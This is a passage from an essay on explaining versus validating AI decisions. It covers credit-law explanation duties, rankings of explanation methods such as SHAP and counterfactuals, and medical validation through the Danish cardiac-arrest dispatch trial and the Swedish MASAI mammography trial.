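| AI Act, Article 86 | Date open to dispute | Affected person | Contestation | The decision, including the model's role |
| US Regulation B | In force | Refused applicant | Finding errors and discrimination | The reasons |
| FDA exemption | In force | Clinician | Appropriate reliance | The reasons for a recommendation |
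| Canada's E-23 | Final, applies from 1 May 2027 | The institution and its supervisor | Control of financial risk | The model |

None of these rules requires an interpretable model. A lender may use a black box if it can produce the explanation the law requires. All of the rules are therefore more permissive than Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

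### Whether technical methods can satisfy the rules

A lender that runs LIME or SHAP on its model and sends out the results may not meet its legal obligations. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods with several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors, and concluded that each area requires different properties, which current methods do not fully provide. The biggest shortcomings were in faithfulness and in estimates of how much confidence an explanation deserves. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), most work on explanation methods aims at technical measures rather than compliance with the AI Act.

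Legal experts also seem unimpressed by the explanations these methods produce. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used nine questionnaires and six interviews to ask people who work on AI and law about explanations of credit decisions under the GDPR. The participants found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but these participants were better placed than most loan applicants to understand the explanations.

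In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to measure how well ten explanation methods fit particular articles of the AI Act. A legal expert on the team first worked out which properties each article requires. On this reading, Article 86 requires an explanation to include only features that influenced the output, leave out none that did, change little between similar cases, resist manipulation to some degree, and be short. The researchers then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT suggested initial ratings, and the researchers changed all of them.

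To get a score, they divide each rating by 5 and average the results within three categories, giving half weight to a partial requirement such as resistance to manipulation. The overall score is the average of the three categories. Applied to Article 86, their ratings and formula give:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
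| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual search | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the technical documentation that developers must prepare and for Article 13, which Sovrano and colleagues assessed together with the Act's rules on human oversight. They stress that the scores indicate promising methods and do not prove compliance.

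The ranking depends heavily on some debatable ratings. DiCE is rated 1 out of 5 for stability because its random search can return different counterfactuals each time. A lender whose model uses few features could search every possible change and get the same answer every time. If DiCE were rated 4 for stability on that basis, it would tie with SHAP at 0.80. The researchers checked that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way.

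SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is also misleading for someone who wants to contest a decision. Exact SHAP values describe the model correctly, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that they predicted the effect of small changes to a feature hardly better than guessing. A counterfactual shows how far a change in the data would have changed the result, which is the information the CJEU suggested. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP as the main evidence and counterfactuals to present results to people who need something simple. For a refused applicant, it makes more sense to use counterfactuals as the main evidence and give SHAP the secondary role.

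Article 86 requires the explanation to cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure, so no method that examines only the model can fully satisfy it. SHAP values, for example, don't show whether a loan officer read an applicant's file or simply accepted the model's recommendation, so that information has to come from the lender.

### Justification instead of technical explanation

Górski goes further, arguing that technical explanation is the wrong standard for consumers. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). People expect a judge to justify a ruling with the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not with the neuron firing patterns behind it. He thinks a bank that uses a credit score should provide the same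 kind of justification. He calls a purely technical explanation a "regulatory fiction" that complies with the law on paper without helping anyone.

Part of his evidence is that people can't use what the methods produce. In earlier studies he took part in, lawyers who saw texts with the most influential passages highlighted were unsure what to make of them. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. The studies show that the usual formats suit developers better than lawyers, but they did not test whether consumers do better with a justification.

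To justify the refusal to the applicant, the bank might state that its records show high debt and a late payment on a particular date, and that 60 percent of past borrowers with both had defaulted. It would add that it refuses loans with a default risk above 35 percent because a default costs it about 1.9 times what it earns on a repaid loan. It would also name the rule that allows it to use this information. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, so a bank would struggle to justify a refusal based on the applicant's friends, even if it explained the model faithfully.

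This explanation is much more useful than a SHAP value of 0.261 because the applicant could dispute the date, the relevance of the records or the choice of threshold. Vredenburgh's argument supports giving her that opportunity. The explanation also meets the objection by Zerilli and colleagues, since it holds the bank to the standard that people already apply to judges.

A justification can seem sound and have nothing to do with how the decision was made. If the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, the bank could still write a convincing letter about her debt and late payment. A judge's written reasons have the same weakness, but a higher court can examine them and overturn a ruling they don't support. Courts have sometimes accepted a justification in place of an explanation of the algorithm. Górski recounts that American courts tolerated the secrecy of COMPAS in the *Loomis*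 case because the decision had a separate rationale.

EU law does not allow a bank to replace the explanation entirely with a justification. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the account has to describe the procedure the company actually applied, so a letter that left out the postcode would break the rules however good its arguments were. Górski's proposal works better as an addition. The bank would use a faithful technical method to establish which facts changed the decision, and then justify relying on those facts. This is compatible with his own broad reading of the right to explanation, which covers both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

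Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. This would make drafting easy, but a fluent letter might persuade people to accept a wrong refusal, as the explanations in the Dublin court experiment may have done. A lender could reduce this risk by checking every fact in the letter against the model, for instance by removing the late payment and confirming that the refusal turns into an approval. That check can't show whether 60 percent of such borrowers really default, so the applicant would also need the lender's test results.

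## Validation as an alternative to explanation

A lender's test results show how often its model is wrong. Some philosophers and doctors think that good enough evidence of this kind makes explanation unnecessary. They write mostly about medicine, which has a long tradition of testing treatments that nobody fully understands. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time.

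### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the most influential case for validation in 2019, when he compared medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand what keeps a bridge standing, so their explanation of a design is good evidence that the bridge is safe. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors use these drugs because experience and trials show that they help.

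Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people who took the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death.

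London therefore wanted regulators to approve a model for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test it on several datasets, compare it with current care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge. The charge also does not apply where a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, which Rudin found to be common with tabular data.

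London, like Caruana, concluded from the pneumonia case that the mistake would have been to use the models for a question that nobody had tested. They are right, but people noticed the mismatch between the models and the question because they could read the asthma rule. A list of approved uses protects patients only if the people who write it know which question the data can answer.

Critics have disputed the comparison with drugs. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) adds that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator has to control the ways the machine can fail.

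Trial results may also transfer less well to new settings for models than for drugs. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who cites a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during development, but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such problems come from the data and the training, so records of how developers built and tested the model reveal them better than explanations of single outputs. This seems correct for the lighting, since the hospital's staff could see the model rejecting images. The differences between drugs and models are mainly a reason to test models more often and in more places.

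### False understanding

Other critics of explanation object that the available explanations are poor. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. It recommends rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to reach those goals, and warns against making explainability a requirement.

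Cinà and colleagues attribute this pessimism to the fact that a doctor often cannot tell whether an explanation of one case makes sense, and falls back on intuition. They reply that the problem mostly concerns images, where a heatmap marks a region without showing what the network detected there. In a patient's records, each feature has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that is sensible. The distinction is fair, though a doctor may still misread the number that the explanation assigns to glucose.

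*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that post hoc explanations can do harm. The reasons they give may not be the model's real ones, so they can give a doctor a false impression of understanding, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding". They may also not help an investigation after a mistake, because a medical device can contain several black boxes and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. A legal duty to explain could also keep developers from using models that are hard to approximate, which may be the most accurate ones for images and genetic data.

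This criticism applies more to surrogates such as LIME than to counterfactuals, which a doctor can check by running the model. Babic and colleagues even suggest letting people request outputs for altered inputs, which amounts to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose for applicants. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still improve people's working knowledge of a black box and help clinicians justify their decisions. An approximation can do this if its readers know where it fails, but readers seldom know that.

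Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require clinical trials for at least some riskier devices. In 2021, most AI-based devices on the American market had only needed to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without any trial. The argument from drugs justifies using black boxes that have passed trials, and because few medical AI devices had passed one, it gave little support to the way regulators were treating them.

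### Other means to the same ends

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether the black box problem is as important as people think. People want interpretability to achieve other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying an output, and there may be other ways to meet those goals. For example, counting a lender's refusals by group is one way to check for discrimination. According to Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper, Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification, much as Górski does.

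The argument about other means is strong when the goal can be stated and measured, but weaker for what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incomplete problems, where nobody has yet identified what to measure. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, note that the concept can still be useful even if other solutions exist.

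### Reasons to believe a black box

Even if a black box is accurate, a doctor needs a good reason to believe its output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that reliability is such a reason. On their view, called computational reliabilism, hospital staff may believe a chemotherapy dose that a system has calculated if the system is a reliable one, although nobody can follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is reliable:

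- Verification and validation compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or an incidental simplification.
- A history of successes and failures shows how well the methods behind it have worked before.
- Expert knowledge allows specialists to judge and approve what it does.

One argument against relying on transparency is that developers often explain a black box with a second algorithm, which the doctor then needs a reason to believe. This is a good objection to accepting explanations on trust. But people can test an explanation against the model, just as they can test the model against patients' outcomes, so reliability can justify belief in explanations too. The objection also doesn't apply to a short rule list, which is its own explanation.

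Durán and Jongsma separate believing a prediction from deciding how to act on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first, and the prediction does not determine which choice is right. Similarly, a lender with a reliable estimate of risk still has to choose a threshold.

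Véliz and colleagues reply that the line between belief and action is not always so clear. A black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a judgment built into it about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient could find it. A reliable model can also become unreliable. In their example, a model learns that people in a certain postcode tend to have severe cancer, which is common there because of a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still predicts it, and patients have unnecessary operations. Because nobody can tell whether a tumor that has been removed would ever have become a threat, they conclude that only randomized trials could reveal this overtreatment.

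### How validation works

Internal validation tests a model on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. External validation uses cases from a different place or time, such as another hospital or a later year. In both, analysts measure discrimination and calibration.

Discrimination is how well a model separates people who have a condition from people who don't. The AUC summarizes it over all thresholds. Once the developer has chosen a threshold for raising an alert, three other measures describe the results:

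- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

The last of these depends heavily on how common the condition is. The Copenhagen model that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest had a sensitivity of 85.0 percent and a specificity of 97.4 percent, according to Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Dispatchers had 77.5 and 99.6 percent. Only about 0.7 percent of calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so these rates mean roughly the following:

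| Per 100,000 calls | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognized | 560 | 510 |
| Cardiac arrests missed | 100 | 150 |
| False alarms | 2,600 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

A difference of 2.2 points in specificity looks small, but it gave the model more than six times as many false alarms.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a default risk of 0.30, about 300 of them will default. A model can discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Suppose the lender's software halves every risk in the loan table by mistake, so the four kinds of applicant get 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.30. Their order is the same, so the AUC does not change. But every risk is now below the threshold of 0.35, so the lender grants every loan, including those to the kind of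 applicant with a 60 percent default rate.

Subgroup checks repeat these measurements for specific groups of people. Suppose one group makes up a twentieth of the cases of a disease, and a model detects 60 percent of the cases in that group and 90 percent of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 88.5 percent, which looks fine. The check needs enough data from each group. A test set with 1,000 sick patients would contain about 50 from this group, so the estimate of 60 percent could be off by about 14 points in either direction. Analysts also have to know which groups to check.

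None of these tests shows what happens when people use the model. To find out, researchers run a randomized trial, in which they randomly assign patients or calls to be handled with or without the model and compare the outcomes. After a successful trial, a hospital still has to monitor the model, because patients, equipment and treatments change. Monitoring could catch the mistake about the closed factory if the hospital learned how severe each cancer was, but early surgery might hide the severity.

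### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model makes no serious errors in 1,000 independent test cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.003. The test therefore rules out failure rates above 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 0.2 percent. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, a model that assesses a million patients would make 3,000 serious errors.

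Observing *n* cases without a failure rules out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 cases, a developer would need about 300,000 cases without a failure. The cases also have to be independent, so 1,000 scans from 50 patients do not count as 1,000 cases.

This bound holds only for cases like those in the test. Suppose a new scanner produces 1 percent of a hospital's images, and the model fails on half of them. The overall failure rate rises by 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the whole range of failure rates consistent with the test. Testing on images from the old scanners, however extensive, would not have revealed this problem, but someone who knew that the model relied on a feature of those images might have predicted it.

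### An accurate model that changed little

The Danish emergency-call trial shows why even well-conducted accuracy tests are not enough. In earlier tests on recorded calls, the model had a sensitivity of 84.1 percent and a specificity of 97.3 percent. It did just as well on live calls, so the validation had succeeded by the usual standards.

Blomberg and colleagues then randomized calls that the model had flagged as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert on their screens for half of these calls and no alert for the rest. Among confirmed arrests, they recognized 296 of 318 with alerts (93.1 percent) and 304 of 336 without them (90.5 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 7. Alerts did not make recognition faster either. If dispatchers had acted on every alert,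 they would have recognized the other 22 arrests in the alert group as well, and the 296 about 20 seconds sooner.

Blomberg and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming a 10-point difference, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5 percent of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The trial could have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit. Recognition without alerts was probably so high because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which may have been the easier ones.

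As Hildt notes, nobody has established why dispatchers ignored alerts. More than four in five alerts were false, so a dispatcher who had learned this had some reason to wait for more evidence. Yet Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would have sent out only 2.7 percent more ambulances. Telling dispatchers this might have changed their behavior as much as explaining each alert. A trial with a third group, who saw alerts with explanations, could determine whether explanations change how dispatchers respond.

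This result supports the demand by London and by Babic and colleagues for trials of models in use, since a form of validation revealed the problem. It is not evidence in favor of explanations, because nobody tried them.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial had a better result. It assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of the negative screening.

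| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this outcome, but not that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without it, under a title about fewer missed cancers, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

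Sensitivity rose significantly, mostly because screening found 29 percent more cancers rather than because there were slightly fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell. However, the AI-supported group had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. On this evidence, a health service with too few radiologists has good reason to adopt the system.

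Radiologists in the MASAI trial received a partial explanation of the AI's output. They saw the risk score and, on examinations with higher scores, marks on the areas that the AI flagged as suspicious. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* describes these marks as showing calcifications and soft-tissue lesions. The marks showed radiologists where to look, which makes the advice easy to check, but not why an area looked suspicious. Medical Device Network reports that the trial's researchers considered access to the scores and marks important because it made radiologists more alert on high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones.

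The trial tested the marks only as part of a package, so it cannot show how much they contributed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, read the images without seeing the AI's results, and that high-scoring examinations went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had selected them. This also worked better than conventional reading. AI can apparently improve screening without guiding the radiologist's first look, as long as its findings reach people who act on them.

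In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists the limits of MASAI: one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine, fairly experienced radiologists, and no data on race or ethnicity. A hospital elsewhere would have to run its own tests before expecting the same results.

### Finding faults before a trial

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations are no substitute for trials, but think choosing between them is a mistake. A hospital can test a model thoroughly and separately ask whether it needs to be explainable. A tool that predicts complications may need explanations if doctors are supposed to assess the reasons behind the risk, but software that speeds up image reconstruction may not.

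They also argue that trial participants often differ from the patients doctors treat in ordinary practice, that results go out of date, and that trials take a lot of time and money. Starting many trials of models whose workings nobody has examined would be wasteful and perhaps dangerous. Developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial, or to find out which patient characteristics to balance between trial groups.

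Discarding models because they seem implausible risks losing useful ones. Suppose a hospital has 20 candidate models, of which 4 would help patients. If it inspects them and discards 8 of the 16 useless models and 1 of the 4 useful ones, it runs 11 trials instead of 20 but loses a useful model. London's examples illustrate this risk, since surgeons once found it implausible that removing less tissue could be as safe. Plausible models can also be harmful, like the cancer model that withheld radiotherapy. A strange explanation is therefore a better reason to run a specific test than to reject a model outright. For example, the pneumonia researchers could have followed up the asthma rule by checking how doctors had treated patients with asthma.

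### Interpretation as a form of testing

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, go further and argue that interpretation can itself be a way to evaluate a model. Two models may give the same outputs on every test case while one relies on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. An account of what happens inside them could reveal the difference, but only if it meets the standards of a scientific claim:

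- It is falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. Developers can then use it to find the cause of a known error and correct it.
- It is reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism again on other runs and slightly different inputs. It can then expose bad reasoning behind a correct output.
- It is predictive, meaning that it indicates which new inputs will cause trouble before anyone has tried them.

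One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Researchers find a unit in the network that is active whenever this happens. If all the doctors in their data are men, the unit might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. Only sentences about doctors who are not men, or men who are not doctors, can show which it responds to.

The network that relied on the word "portable" in chest X-rays shows how an explanation could extend ordinary validation. If the network uses the word, covering it will change some outputs, which a developer can check in an afternoon, and the network will do worse in hospitals that don't print the word.

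Lee and colleagues admit that many current methods fall short of their standards. Changing a feature inside a network often affects several behaviors at once, or has an effect on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one case, a feature linked to a language model's refusals in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

One of their own examples also supports conventional testing. Models that judged whether one sentence follows from another scored well on popular datasets, but when researchers withheld one of the two sentences, the models could often still answer correctly. The researchers discovered this shortcut without looking inside the models. The case for interpretation as evaluation therefore rests mostly on what better methods could do. Still, it shows that explanation and validation can be parts of one process, in which researchers use an explanation to predict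 where a model will fail and then test the prediction.

### Goals that validation can and cannot meet

Validation is the best way to decide whether a tool should be in use. A trial such as MASAI tests this directly, and no explanation of the software could have shown that radiologists would do well with it. Validation can also reveal unequal error rates, as long as someone has recorded the relevant groups and knows the true outcomes. It can partly help a doctor decide when to rely on a model's advice, by showing that the model performs poorly on certain kinds of patient. It finds unforeseen faults only if the test happens to include cases where they occur.

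Validation can't give one person the reasons for a decision about her. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that 60 percent of people with her recorded features default, and that careful tests have confirmed this. She still doesn't know which features the lender recorded, so she can't discover that a late payment on her record was a clerk's mistake. The test results would be the same whether or not her record was correct, and she couldn't learn from them that clearing her debt would get her the loan. A lower error rate would make it less likely that she had been wronged, but it wouldn't help her prove it if she had been.

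The case for validation is also stronger in diagnosis than in lending or bail. Doctor and patient both want the right answer, and a biopsy or the course of the disease often reveals it later. A lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never finds out whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial. So in lending and bail, where people are most likely to want to challenge a decision, errors against them are the hardest for validation to detect.

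Babic and colleagues accept one exception within medicine. They would prefer an interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, when a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one. Patients are then competing for treatment, and those who miss out can ask what rule the hospital applied and whether it applied the rule correctly to them.
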